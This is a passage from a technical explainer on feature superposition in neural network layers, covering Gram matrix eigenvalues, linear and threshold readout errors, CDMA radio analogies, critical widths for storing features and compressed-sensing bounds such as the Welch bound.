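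Morrow also considered how errors cluster. The delays stay constant while a user sends a packet of data, so all its bits face the same level of interference. Without error correction, this raises the average chance that a whole packet arrives intact, because the errors concentrate in fewer packets. False detections cluster in a similar way when K varies. With a cut-off of 1 and either 20 or 80 active features, inputs average 6 false detections each, but almost half have none.

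## What does the spectrum of the Gram matrix say about linear readout error?

The calculations so far treat one readout at a time and always project onto the feature's own direction. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G describe all n readouts together and show how much the error can fall with better readout vectors.

### What an eigenvalue measures

Projecting an activation onto every feature direction turns the feature values x into the readouts Gx. If x is an eigenvector of G, every readout equals the true feature value multiplied by the same number, the eigenvalue λ. The spectrum is the full set of these eigenvalues. An eigenvector with λ = 1 is read out exactly, while one with λ = 0 produces no activation, so no readout of any kind can recover it.

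The three features at 120 degrees to one another show both effects. The pattern (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0 because the three directions cancel. The pattern (1, −1, 0) gives readouts of (3/2, −3/2, 0), so its eigenvalue is 3/2, as it is for every other pattern whose values sum to zero.

The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is n. Since G has rank at most m, at least n − m of the eigenvalues are zero, and the other m average n/m, the load. In the running example, 9,000 eigenvalues are zero and the remaining 1,000 average 10.

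The nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the frame operator F = WWᵀ, an m-by-m matrix that acts on the layer's own space. The eigenvectors of F give m perpendicular axes. The eigenvalue for an axis with unit vector e is Σᵢ(wᵢ·e)², the total squared length of the feature directions along that axis. Each of the n feature directions has a squared length of 1, so the m eigenvalues of F sum to n. In a tight frame, each eigenvalue is n/m.

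### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Random placement shares the length out less evenly. The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, gives the spectrum when n and m are both large and their ratio is fixed. A fraction 1 − m/n of the eigenvalues of G are zero. The others have the density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ)

between the two edges

λ₋ = (√(n/m) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(n/m) + 1)².

In the running example, the edges are about 4.7 and 17.3. The density peaks near 7.4, but its longer upper tail raises the mean to 10.

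The original law assumes a matrix with independent entries, but the coordinates of a unit vector are slightly dependent. Verdú and Shamai (1999), in *Spectral Efficiency of CDMA with Random Spreading*, showed that vectors of independent normal numbers give the same limiting eigenvalue distribution whether or not they are scaled to unit length. Dörnemann, Fleermann and Heiny (2025), in *Ties, Tails and Spectra*, extended the law to a much broader class of random vectors on the unit sphere.

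Real layers are finite, so the edges of the spectrum are not perfectly sharp. According to TU Berlin's textbook chapter *The Marchenko-Pastur Law*, the variation in the eigenvalues at the edges shrinks in proportion to the matrix size to the power −2/3, and the variation in the middle shrinks faster. In the running example, the largest eigenvalue should differ by less than 0.1 between most draws. According to the chapter, some texts define the law's ratio as rows over columns and others as columns over rows, so the same formula may appear with m/n in place of n/m.

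This range is wide because the eigenvectors depend on the directions already drawn. They include the axes along which the total squared length is largest and smallest, and a space of 1,000 dimensions has a great many possible axes. Along an axis fixed in advance, the total squared length is a sum of 10,000 small independent terms, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of only 0.14.

The overlaps determine the spread of the nonzero eigenvalues. The squared eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its squared entries, which averages n + n(n − 1)/m for random directions. Dividing by m and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of about n/m for the nonzero eigenvalues, so their standard deviation is about √(n/m), or 3.2 in the running example. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean, so the spectrum becomes relatively more even as the load rises. The largest nonzero eigenvalue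 is about 34 times the smallest at a load of 2, but only about 1.5 times at a load of 100.

### Three linear readouts

Suppose the features are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. (The features in the running example have a nonzero mean, but a bias removes its effect.) We measure the mean squared error per feature in units of the feature's variance, so a readout that ignores the activation and always guesses the mean has an error of 1.

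The error of the plain tied readout is the crosstalk variance calculated earlier. In these units, it is the sum of the squared overlaps, which averages (n − 1)/m, or about n/m. At a load of n/m = 10, the readout's error is therefore about ten times the error of guessing the average.

The readout loses the 9,000 patterns with eigenvalue 0, which adds 0.9 to the error per feature. It returns the other 1,000 about ten times too large, which adds 9.1.

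Multiplying every readout by a constant c reduces the second part. The error becomes

(1 − c)² + c²n/m,

where the first term is lost signal and the second is the remaining crosstalk. The best constant is c = m/(n + m), and the error is then n/(n + m). In the running example c is 1/11 and the error is 0.909. Rescaling shrinks signal and crosstalk alike, however, so active features are no easier to detect than before.

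The best untied readout uses the vector vᵢ = F⁻¹wᵢ. This divides the activation along each axis by that axis's eigenvalue and then projects the result onto the feature's direction. It recovers every surviving pattern at its true size, so the error, 1 − m/n per feature, comes only from the n − m lost patterns. Shi and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do better. Any linear readout multiplies the feature values by a matrix of rank at most m, and every such matrix differs from the n-by-n identity by at least n − m in total squared error.

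The table gives the errors at three loads. The last column is for a tight frame and the other errors are for random directions.

| Load | Nonzero eigenvalues | Plain tied | Best rescaled tied | Best untied | Plain tied, tight frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 to 5.8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.7 to 17.3 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 81 to 121 | 100 | 0.9901 | 0.99 | 99 |

The rescaled tied readout does worse than the untied one because a single constant cannot suit every eigenvalue. With c = 1/11, a pattern at the upper edge of the spectrum in the running example comes back at 1.57 times its true size and one at the lower edge at 0.43 times. The error this adds for each surviving pattern is

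variance of λ / (mean of λ² over the nonzero eigenvalues),

which for random directions is 1/(1 + n/m), or 1/11 at a load of 10. One pattern in ten survives, so the cost per feature is 1/110, the difference between 0.909 and 0.9.

In a tight frame the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so multiplying by m/n restores every surviving pattern, and the rescaled tied readout is as good as the untied one. A tight frame also minimises the total squared overlap, which gives the plain tied readout its lowest possible error. That error is still n/m times the error of the best untied readout, as Shi and colleagues point out.

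With the best untied readout, the total error is n − m for any arrangement of the features whose directions span all m dimensions. This holds even if a layer gives m features a dimension each and discards the rest, in which case all the error falls on the discarded features. This is why the linear version of the toy autoencoder gains nothing from superposition.

None of these errors depends on the firing probability. Making features rarer lowers the crosstalk, but it also lowers the features' variance by nearly the same factor. A linear readout therefore recovers at most a fraction m/n of the variance, however sparse the features are. Only a nonlinear readout, such as a threshold readout, can use sparsity to improve accuracy.

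### The same readouts in radio

Engineers derived equivalent results for radio systems with random signatures. The main sources are a paper by Verdú and Shamai and Tse and Hanly's *Linear Multiuser Receivers* (1999). Their terms translate to superposition as follows.

| Radio | Features in a layer |
|---|---|
| User | Feature |
| Signature or spreading sequence | Feature direction |
| Degrees of freedom, or chips per symbol | Dimensions, m |
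| Users per degree of freedom | Load, n/m |
| Received power | Variance of the feature |
| Matched filter | Tied readout |
| Linear MMSE receiver | Best untied readout |
| Signal-to-interference ratio (SIR) | Signal variance divided by the variance of crosstalk and noise |

MMSE stands for minimum mean squared error. The radio model also includes background noise, which corresponds to any part of an activation the features do not account for. With the best rescaling, a readout's error is 1/(1 + SIR), so results about the SIR convert into the errors in the previous table.

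For the matched filter with negligible background noise, the SIR is m/n and the error is n/(n + m), as before. The MMSE receiver takes more work. *A Unified Approach to Energy-Efficient Power Control in Large CDMA Systems* (2007) gives its performance as the solution of

1/η = 1 + α E[Γ/(1 + ηΓ)],

where α is the load, Γ is a user's signal-to-noise ratio without interference, and η is the fraction of that ratio that remains once the other users transmit. If all users have equal power, the SIR is S = ηΓ. As the noise vanishes, Γ grows without limit and the equation reduces to 1/S = α/(1 + S). For loads above 1 its solution is S = 1/(α − 1), which gives an error of 1 − m/n.

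The two ratios, 1/α and 1/(α − 1), differ by one unit of load. Tse and Hanly show what this means for capacity. For any target SIR, the MMSE receiver supports one more user per degree of freedom than the matched filter. If a tied readout can tolerate at most 10 features per dimension, the best untied readout can tolerate 11. In the running example, the best untied readout lowers the standard deviation of the crosstalk, relative to the signal, from 0.26 to 0.24. The benefit is much larger at a load of 2, where the variance of the crosstalk halves.

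Tse and Hanly attribute the advantage to the eigenvalues. Interference is "white" if it is equally strong along every axis, and a matched filter is then the best linear receiver. With few interfering users and many dimensions, each interferer is nearly perpendicular to the user of interest, and the interference is close to white. With many users and few dimensions, the interference averages out to nearly equal strength along every axis. When both numbers grow in proportion, neither argument applies and the eigenvalues stay uneven. Tse and Hanly report that the difference in capacity disappears if the signatures are optimal rather than random.

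The MMSE receiver has a further advantage when powers differ. A user with 100 times the usual power adds 100 times the usual interference to a matched filter, but only about nine times the usual interference to an MMSE receiver at a load of 10 with little noise. Increasing that user's power further would add little more. The MMSE receiver reduces its response along the strong user's direction, which slightly weakens the desired signal. A tied readout cannot do this because it does not depend on the other features.

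Another receiver, the decorrelator, cancels all interference by projecting onto the part of a user's signature that is perpendicular to every other signature. This works at loads below 1, but above that the other signatures span the whole space, so no perpendicular part remains. Tse and Hanly find that the decorrelator's SIR falls to zero as the load reaches 1. Verdú and Shamai note that a version based on the pseudo-inverse still works at higher loads, though it cannot remove all the interference. Without background noise, this version is the best untied readout.

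These formulas are limits for large systems but are reasonably accurate for small ones. Tse and Hanly simulated 80 users with random signatures of length 128, and the users' SIRs varied by about 1 dB (roughly 25%) around the predicted value. *Randomly Spread CDMA* explains that a prediction doesn't need the particular signatures drawn because the eigenvalues determine a linear receiver's performance, and in large systems they are almost the same for every draw.

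Verdú and Shamai also compared random signatures with optimal ones for a receiver that decodes all users jointly and is not restricted to linear methods. Random signatures reduce its capacity by at most half, and the loss vanishes at very low and very high loads. When the load is above 1 and there is little background noise, linear receivers perform far worse than joint decoding. Their SIR then cannot exceed a fixed limit however strong the signals are, while the capacity of joint decoding keeps growing.

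### Eigenspaces and individual features

The eigenvalues alone determine the average error over all features, but the error on one feature also depends on how its direction lies relative to the eigenvectors. This dependence hardly matters when directions are random. Tse and Hanly prove that in a large system, a random direction has about the same share of its squared length along every eigenvector. Trained directions may favour some eigenvectors over others.

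Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study this with the frame operator in *Spectral Superposition*. An eigenspace is the set of all directions with the same eigenvalue. They calculate the share of each feature's squared length that falls in each eigenspace, and call this distribution the feature's spectral measure. A feature is localised if it lies entirely in one eigenspace and delocalised if it extends over many.

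Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. The Gram matrix shows two blocks if the features are listed in this order, but shuffling the list can hide them. The frame operator is the same for any order. It has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, so its eigenspaces recover the two groups. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so they cause each other no crosstalk.

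A table of overlaps contains the same information, but groups are hard to see among fifty million pairs. Ivanov and colleagues argue that this group structure may be meaningful. Some features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, while others, such as the days of the week, may share a subspace because of how they relate to one another. However, eigenspaces don't always separate such groups. Two triangles in perpendicular planes both have eigenvalue 3/2, so they share one four-dimensional eigenspace even though neither interferes with the other.

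The spectral measure also gives the error on each feature. For a direction of unit length, let κᵢ be the average of λ over feature i's spectral measure, and let ℓᵢ be the average of 1/λ. Then:

- the plain tied readout has an error of κᵢ − 1;
- a tied readout with the best constant for that feature has an error of 1 − 1/κᵢ;
- the best untied readout has an error of 1 − ℓᵢ.

The average of 1/λ is never less than 1 divided by the average of λ, so the untied readout is at least as good. The two are equal only if the feature lies in a single eigenspace.

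1/κᵢ is the feature's "dimensionality", which Elhage and colleagues introduced as the fraction of a dimension dedicated to the feature. It is 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair and 2/3 for each feature in a triangle. The features' dimensionalities add up to at most m. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum reaches m, every feature is localised and the features within each eigenspace form a tight frame. A tied readout then has no more error than an untied one, provided it is rescaled by a separate constant for each eigenspace.

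Ivanov and colleagues tested whether trained networks reach this limit by training 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features each, at widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities summed to approximately m throughout. Features were more localised in models with dense inputs, and at high sparsity some spread across many eigenspaces.

This evidence looks weaker at high loads when compared with random placement. For random directions the sum is about mn/(n + m). At a width of 512, where the load is 2, this is only two-thirds of m, so a trained model that reaches m clearly has a better arrangement than random. At a width of 16, where the load is 64, random directions already reach 98% of m, although every feature extends over all 16 axes. The theorem requires the sum to equal m exactly, and at high loads a sum close to m is weak evidence of localisation. Ivanov and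 colleagues caution that they have verified the condition only in toy models and that nobody has directly measured localisation in larger networks.

### Comparing two networks

The Gram matrix also affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often measure the similarity of two networks by comparing their activations on the same inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied how such measures behave when both networks contain exactly the same features but place them in different directions.

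Representational similarity analysis, one of these measures, calculates how similar the activations for each pair of inputs are in each network, and then correlates the two sets of results. For many inputs with independent, zero-mean features of equal variance, Liu, Issa and colleagues show that the score depends only on the two Gram matrices:

alignment ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)).

This treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit.

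If the two placements are random and independent, both matrices have ones on the diagonal, but their off-diagonal overlaps are unrelated, so the products of those overlaps average to zero. The numerator is therefore about n, while each trace in the denominator is about n + n²/m. The alignment is close to m/(m + n − 2), with a small correction that depends on the distribution of the matrix entries. In the running example, the alignment is 0.09, where 1 means identical geometry.

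This is also the fraction of feature variance that the best rescaled tied readout recovers, because both calculations compare the diagonal of a Gram matrix with its total squared size. A third measure is the fraction of variance explained when linear regression is used to predict one network's activations from the other's. For independent random placements, this is about m/n, the same fraction that the best untied readout recovers. Simulations with random Gaussian matrices agreed with the predictions for all three measures.

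Low scores of this kind can put pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same formula, two 1,000-dimensional networks that share all 10,000 features score 0.09, while two 5,000-dimensional networks that share only half of their 10,000 features would score about 0.17. Liu, Issa and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

The features may still be recoverable. Liu, Issa and colleagues trained pairs of networks to compress sparse features and then reconstruct them with a nonlinear decoder that keeps only the k largest outputs. The similarity of the raw activations fell as the width shrank. When they used one network's reconstructed features instead, the similarity stayed near 1 until the width dropped to about k ln(n/k), which is 265 dimensions in the running example.

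Liu, Issa and colleagues also compared pretrained vision and language models. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, gave higher similarity between models than the raw activations did. Superposition would predict this, but the result does not test the formula, because the models' true features are unknown. They also describe independent random placement as the worst case for alignment, since networks with similar designs and training may arrive at related arrangements.

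## How does a threshold in the readout change the error?

In the running example, a threshold readout removes most of the error, because nearly all the readouts contain only crosstalk and the threshold sets most of them to zero. But the threshold's negative bias also lowers the readouts of the 50 or so active features and sets the weakest of them to zero.

The limit on linear readouts does not apply to a readout with a threshold. As Borobia and colleagues point out, the readouts on inactive features can be large before the threshold is applied, as long as crosstalk stays below the cut-off. Guo and colleagues used what they call the random-projection approximation to calculate how far the error falls in the toy autoencoder when all features are equally important and equally frequent.

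### Gaussian noise through a ReLU

The approximation gives every feature direction the same length s and every readout the same bias b. A feature with value x then has the output

ReLU(s²(x + C) + b),

where C is the crosstalk that directions of length 1 would produce. The next step replaces C with normal noise that has mean zero and the same variance σ² for every feature. For random directions, σ² is k E[v²]/m. Guo and colleagues use the Welch bound for the average squared overlap, which lowers σ² from 0.067 to 0.060 in the running example and makes almost no difference when m is much smaller than n.

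This replacement is nearly exact for some kinds of random directions. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw every coordinate of every direction from a normal distribution and prove that, once the activation vector h is fixed, the readouts of the inactive features are independent normal variables with variance ‖h‖²/m.

The average loss per feature has one part for inactive features and one for active features:

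loss = (1 − k/n) E[ReLU(s²C + b)²] + (k/n) E[(ReLU(s²(v + C) + b) − v)²].

Suppose the noise is small and s is close to 1. Write the bias as b = −βσ, so that β counts the standard deviations of noise by which the bias lowers each readout. An inactive feature has a nonzero output only when its crosstalk exceeds βσ. The average squared output, or leakage, is σ²g(β), where

g(β) = (1 + β²)Φ(−β) − βφ(β)

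and φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. With no bias, the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and g is 0.5. It falls to 0.075 at β = 1, 0.006 at β = 2 and 0.0002 at β = 3.

An active feature loses βσ from its readout. Longer feature directions can make up for part of this loss because they raise the signal. If s² = 1 + aσ, the output for a feature of value v is off by σ(av − β), plus the noise. Were all active values equal, a = β/v would cancel the error completely. When they vary, no single a suits all of them, and the best choice, a = βE[v]/E[v²], leaves an average squared error of

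β²σ² × σ_v²/E[v²],

where σ_v² is the variance of the active values. In the running example σ_v² is 1/3 and E[v²] is 4/3, so a quarter of the squared loss of signal remains. Elhage and colleagues had found the same compensation in their trained pentagons, where directions slightly longer than 1 offset a slightly negative bias.

The parts add up to

loss ≈ σ² { g(β) + (k/n)[β²σ_v²/E[v²] + 1] }.

The 1 in the square brackets is the noise that stays on the active features.

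### The best bias

The table evaluates this expression for the running example with random directions. All losses are in thousandths.

| β | Leakage on inactive features | Lost signal | Noise on active features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 33.7 |
| 1 | 5.02 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 5.44 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 2.4 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 3.26 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.22 |

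Leakage falls roughly as exp(−β²/2), while the lost signal grows only as β². Inactive features outnumber active ones by about n/k to 1, so a more negative bias lowers the loss until exp(−β²/2) is about as small as k/n. This gives

β ≈ √(2 ln(n/k)).

The best bias is therefore about √(2 ln(n/k)) noise standard deviations below zero. In the running example this is 3.26, but the minimum in the table is near 2.4. The formula is a limit for extremely sparse features, and it ignores a factor of about 1/β³ in the leakage that makes a milder bias sufficient.

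In the same limit, the lost signal is much larger than the other two terms. Substituting β² = 2 ln(n/k) and σ² = k E[v²]/m gives the loss per feature:

loss ≈ 2σ_v² k² ln(n/k)/(nm).

One factor of k comes from the number of active features that lose signal, and the other from the number of crosstalk terms in each readout. For the running example, the formula gives 0.00088. This is close to the 0.00092 in the table partly because the formula overestimates the lost signal and leaves out the noise on active features, and these two errors offset each other.

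The noise in the running example has a standard deviation of a quarter of the average signal, which is not really small. Minimising the original loss numerically, without the small-noise assumption, gives a loss of about 0.0012. The best s² is then about 1.5, which amplifies the noise as well as the signal. The best cut-off on the readout is about 0.65, or 2.5 standard deviations. On a typical input, this cut-off sets about 16 of the 50 active features to zero, nearly all of which have values well below average. About 60 inactive features still pass, with an average output of only 0.13.

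### Comparison with linear readouts

The next table compares the loss per feature for random directions at two widths. The linear readouts include a bias that removes their constant offset.

| Readout | m = 1,000 | m = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the feature's mean | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| Plain tied | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Best untied linear | 0.0060 | 0.0053 |
| Threshold, by the formula | 0.00088 | 0.00044 |

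Doubling the width halves the loss of the threshold readout but lowers the loss of the best linear readout by only 11%. The best linear readout's error is 1 − m/n times the features' variance, so it stays close to that variance until m is a sizeable fraction of n. The plain tied readout's loss also falls as 1/m, but it starts much higher because this readout lets through all the crosstalk on inactive features.

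Unlike the linear readouts, the threshold readout explains more of each feature's variance when features are sparser. By the formula, it leaves 13% of the variance unexplained in the running example, compared with 90% for the best linear readout. If every feature were a tenth as frequent, so that k = 5, the threshold readout would leave 2% unexplained and the best linear readout would still leave 90%.

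### Storing or discarding a feature

A model can also leave a feature out by giving its direction a length of zero. If the output for that feature is always zero, the loss is (k/n)E[v²], or 0.0067 in the running example. A constant output equal to the feature's mean, 0.005, lowers the loss only to 0.0066. Neither loss depends on the width.

Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in the smallest case, two features and one dimension. The model can represent only one of the features, or it can store both in opposite directions and fail to recover inputs where both are active. As they varied the features' sparsity and relative importance, the best option changed abruptly.

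When there are many rare and equally frequent features, allowing some overlap always lowers the loss. Guo and colleagues prove this by starting with m features in perpendicular directions and adding one more in the direction opposite to one of them. In the running example, storing the extra feature removes a loss of 0.0066. The two features interfere only when both are active, which adds about 0.00003 to the loss. The model with the lowest loss therefore always stores more than m features, but it may still discard some of the rest.

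To find the best number, suppose the model stores r features and discards the others. Discarded features have no direction and cause no crosstalk, so the noise variance on each stored feature is proportional to r. Let D be the loss on a discarded feature and L the loss per feature when all n are stored. The average loss is

(r/n)² L + (1 − r/n) D.

The first term grows as the square of r because each extra stored feature has an error of its own and also adds crosstalk to all the others. The minimum is at r/n = D/(2L), or at r = n if that ratio exceeds 1. Storing every feature is therefore best only if L is at most half of D. This sets the critical width,

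m* = 4σ_v² k ln(n/k)/E[v²],

which is about 265 in the running example.

The table shows why the change occurs at twice the width given by a simpler comparison of the two losses for a single feature. That comparison puts the change where L = D, at a width of about 132.

| Width m | Best share of features to store | Loss at the best share | Loss if all are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 0.0060 | 0.0177 |
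| 132 | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0067 |
| 265 | 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

At a width of 132, storing every feature and discarding every feature give the same loss, but storing half the features gives a loss 25% lower because each stored feature receives only half the crosstalk. As the width grows beyond 132, storing another feature is worthwhile as long as its benefit exceeds the harm to the features already stored.

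These numbers are rough because they rely on the small-noise formula, but at a width of 265 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average signal. Minimising the Gaussian loss numerically gives a critical width of about 340 for the running example.

### Experiments with equally frequent features

Guo and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder with n = 10,000 and k = 50 at a range of widths. Each run started from random directions of length 1 and biases of zero. It lasted 30,000 steps, each with a fresh batch of 10,000 inputs. They repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the results varied too little to see on their graphs.

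At small widths, the features split into two groups. One group had directions of almost zero length, and the other, the stored features, had directions with lengths of order 1. Lengths and biases were nearly equal within each group. All the features had the same frequency and importance, so the split did not come from differences in the data. As the width increased, more features were stored, until all of them were.

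To count the stored features without choosing a cut-off for length, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio,

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴,

where sᵢ is the length of direction i. If r directions have equal length and the rest have none, this ratio is exactly r. The fraction r/n rose smoothly to 1, so Guo and colleagues call the change a continuous phase transition. Strictly, it is sharp only in the limit where k and m are large and n is much larger than both.

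Even below the transition, the models stored more features than they had dimensions. The simple formula predicts that the number of stored features per dimension is constant in this range, at n/m*, or about 38 in the running example. In the trained models, this ratio instead peaked around the transition. Guo and colleagues explain that it would be constant only if ln(n/k) were much larger than 1, which experiments cannot reach.

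The loss fell slowly with width below the transition and roughly as 1/m above it. Guo and colleagues then varied k at fixed n. In narrow models, the loss grew in proportion to k because it came mostly from discarded features, each of which adds loss in proportion to its frequency. In wide models, the loss came from crosstalk and grew roughly as k², with the logarithmic correction in the formula.

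The critical width scaled as k ln(n/k). When Guo and colleagues divided each width by this quantity, the transitions for different values of k lined up, which supports the scaling but not the exact prefactor. In one comparison at k = 50, they treated widths of 350 and above as full representation, which agrees better with the numerical estimate of 340 than with 265.

The best bias for a discarded feature is its mean, 0.005, but the trained biases usually ended up negative. Once the ReLU outputs zero on every input, the gradient of the bias is also zero, so training cannot correct it. The extra loss is only 0.000025.

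### Where the approximation fails

The Gaussian approximation slightly overestimates the loss of trained models, because their crosstalk is skewed and less of it passes through the ReLU than the approximation predicts. Guo and colleagues found that the skew depends mainly on m/n and vanishes as that ratio goes to zero, so they attribute the overestimate to finite size.

The simple formula for m* also gets the effect of σ_v, the spread of active values, wrong. It predicts that the critical width is zero when all active values are equal and grows with σ_v. In experiments with k = 16, Guo and colleagues kept the mean value at 1 and raised σ_v from 0 to 1/√3, and the critical width fell. The formula includes only the lost signal, which is zero when all active values are equal. It omits the leakage and the noise on active features, which remain even then. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure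 mainly to the nonlinearity of the loss. Their numerical version of the approximation, which keeps all the terms, reproduces the downward trend.

The calculation also assumes that all features are equally frequent. When frequencies differ, the rarest features are stored last. Guo and colleagues have not tested whether the results extend to other architectures and losses. As possible evidence from language models, they cite work by Sarkar and Deka on small models trained to imitate a larger one. The loss of these models levelled off at a floor when their width was below a value proportional to k ln(n/k).

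### Recovering the active features with one threshold

The quantity k ln(n/k) also appears in compressed sensing, where recovering n values, only k of them nonzero, takes on the order of that many measurements. Elhage and colleagues had already used such results to conclude that the number of features in superposition can grow only linearly with m, with a factor that depends on sparsity. Compressed-sensing algorithms are in principle much more powerful than a single network layer, so if no algorithm can recover the features from m dimensions, the layer cannot either.

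Guo and colleagues suggest a second interpretation of m*, as the width below which a single threshold can no longer decode a fixed set of directions. They cite *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* by Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026). Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the toy autoencoder's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but with features that are either 0 or 1, and ask whether the outputs are nonzero for exactly the active features. This test would be too strict for continuous values, because some active features would be too weak to detect.

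Their first theorem covers random inputs. The cut-off for each feature is its average crosstalk plus half its signal. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a sum of bounded independent terms strays far from its mean, bounds the chance that crosstalk puts a feature on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the directions form a tight frame and no overlap is large, all n features are read correctly with high probability as long as k is well below m/ln n. The required width is therefore of order k ln n, close to the order of m*.

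The constants in this guarantee are conservative. In the running example, with a 1% chance of failure, it would cover fewer than four active features even if all overlaps had the smallest possible size. Li and colleagues give a sharp result for binary features in random directions. The width at which one common threshold begins to identify every feature correctly is about

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

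The first square root estimates the most extreme crosstalk among the k active features, in standard deviations, and the second does the same for the n − k inactive ones. Below this width, the highest inactive readout tends to exceed the lowest active one, so no cut-off can separate the two groups. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives a width of about 2,500. The square roots overestimate the extremes in a system of this size, and exact normal quantiles give about 1,700.

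The critical width and the width for error-free detection therefore depend on k and n in similar ways, but they are far apart. Between about 340 and 1,700 dimensions, a model can minimise its squared error by storing every feature, even though a single threshold will usually misclassify some of them. A small false output adds very little to the squared error but is still a failure under exact detection.

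Ivanitskiy and colleagues also consider the stricter requirement that one set of biases work for every input with at most k active features. For unit-length directions, they prove that this is possible exactly when, for each feature, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps is less than 1. The positive overlaps determine the feature's highest possible readout when it is inactive, and the negative ones determine its lowest when it is active. For three directions at 120 degrees, every overlap is −½, so the condition holds for k = 2 but fails for k = 3.

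For random directions, this requirement limits k to about √m, compared with about m/ln n for typical inputs. In one illustration of the difference, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every overlap has a size of 1/7. A cut-off of 6/7 correctly identifies the six active features of the input shown, but the theorem guarantees success on every input only when at most three features are active.

### Cancelling interference repeatedly

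A decoder that uses the activation more than once can do much better than a single threshold. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) describes one that starts with the same tied readout. It thresholds the readouts to estimate the feature values, subtracts their contribution from the activation, and projects what is left onto the feature directions again. The crosstalk in the second round comes only from errors in the estimates. In the running example, the first threshold leaves a loss of about 0.0012 per feature, or 12 over all 10,000 features. Dividing this total by the 1,000 dimensions gives a crosstalk variance of about 0.012 in the next round, down from 0.067.

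Simply repeating these steps works less well than this calculation suggests, because the estimates depend on the same directions that produce the crosstalk. The crosstalk in later rounds is therefore not fresh random noise. Donoho and colleagues correct for this by adding a multiple of the previous remainder at each step. With this correction, a formula that treats the crosstalk in every round as fresh Gaussian noise accurately predicts the error.

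Below a certain number of active features, the predicted error goes to zero. According to *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010), the boundary lies where the worst-case error of thresholding, in units of the noise variance, equals m/n. For features that are never negative, this condition is

m/n = min over β of [(1 − k/n) g(β) + (k/n)(1 + β²)],

with the same leakage function g as before. In the running example the boundary is at about 310 dimensions. At that width, a single threshold still leaves roughly half the loss of discarding every feature, while the repeated decoder can recover every value almost exactly. At 1,000 dimensions, each round leaves at most about 31% of the previous squared error.

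Donoho and colleagues tested the boundary on problems with 1,000 unknowns, running up to 1,000 rounds on each of 50 random problems per setting. The observed boundary between failure and success closely matched both the prediction and the known limit for linear programming, a slower method that finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Full reconstruction is reliable only when there are enough dimensions for the number of active features. When there are too few dimensions, a single thresholding step can be more stable against noise than full reconstruction, according to *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2010).

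## How much better than random can any arrangement be?

Most of the error estimates so far assume random feature directions. A better arrangement could reduce the noise on a typical input only slightly, because the average squared overlap sets that noise and random placement already brings this average close to its lowest possible value. A careful arrangement can, however, make the largest overlap several times smaller, which matters for guarantees that cover every input.

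### The Welch bound

The lower limit on the average comes from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G. These add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if m numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Here each would be n/m, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(n/m)² = n²/m.

The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of G, and the diagonal entries contribute n to it. The overlaps therefore satisfy

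Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

Dividing by the n(n − 1) terms gives the Welch bound:

mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

L. R. Welch published the bound in 1974 in a paper on signals for communications. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives it from eigenvalues in this way and shows that only tight frames reach it.

For random directions the mean squared overlap is 1/m, so the best arrangement multiplies the noise variance by about 1 − m/n. This halves the variance at a load of 2, but cuts it by only 10% at a load of 10 and 1% at a load of 100. In the running example the variance falls from 0.067 to 0.060. If the noise is normal, the number of false detections per input at a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 263 to about 205.

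Tight frames are easy to build when the load is a whole number. An orthonormal basis is a set of m perpendicular unit directions. In the running example, ten of these bases, each rotated at random, form a tight frame. A feature has no overlap with the other 999 directions in its own basis, and its squared overlaps with the 1,000 directions of any other basis add up to exactly 1. Its squared overlaps with all other features therefore add up to 9, compared with about 10 for random directions. The 9,000 overlaps with other bases are no smaller on average than random ones, so the whole gain comes from the 999 zeros.

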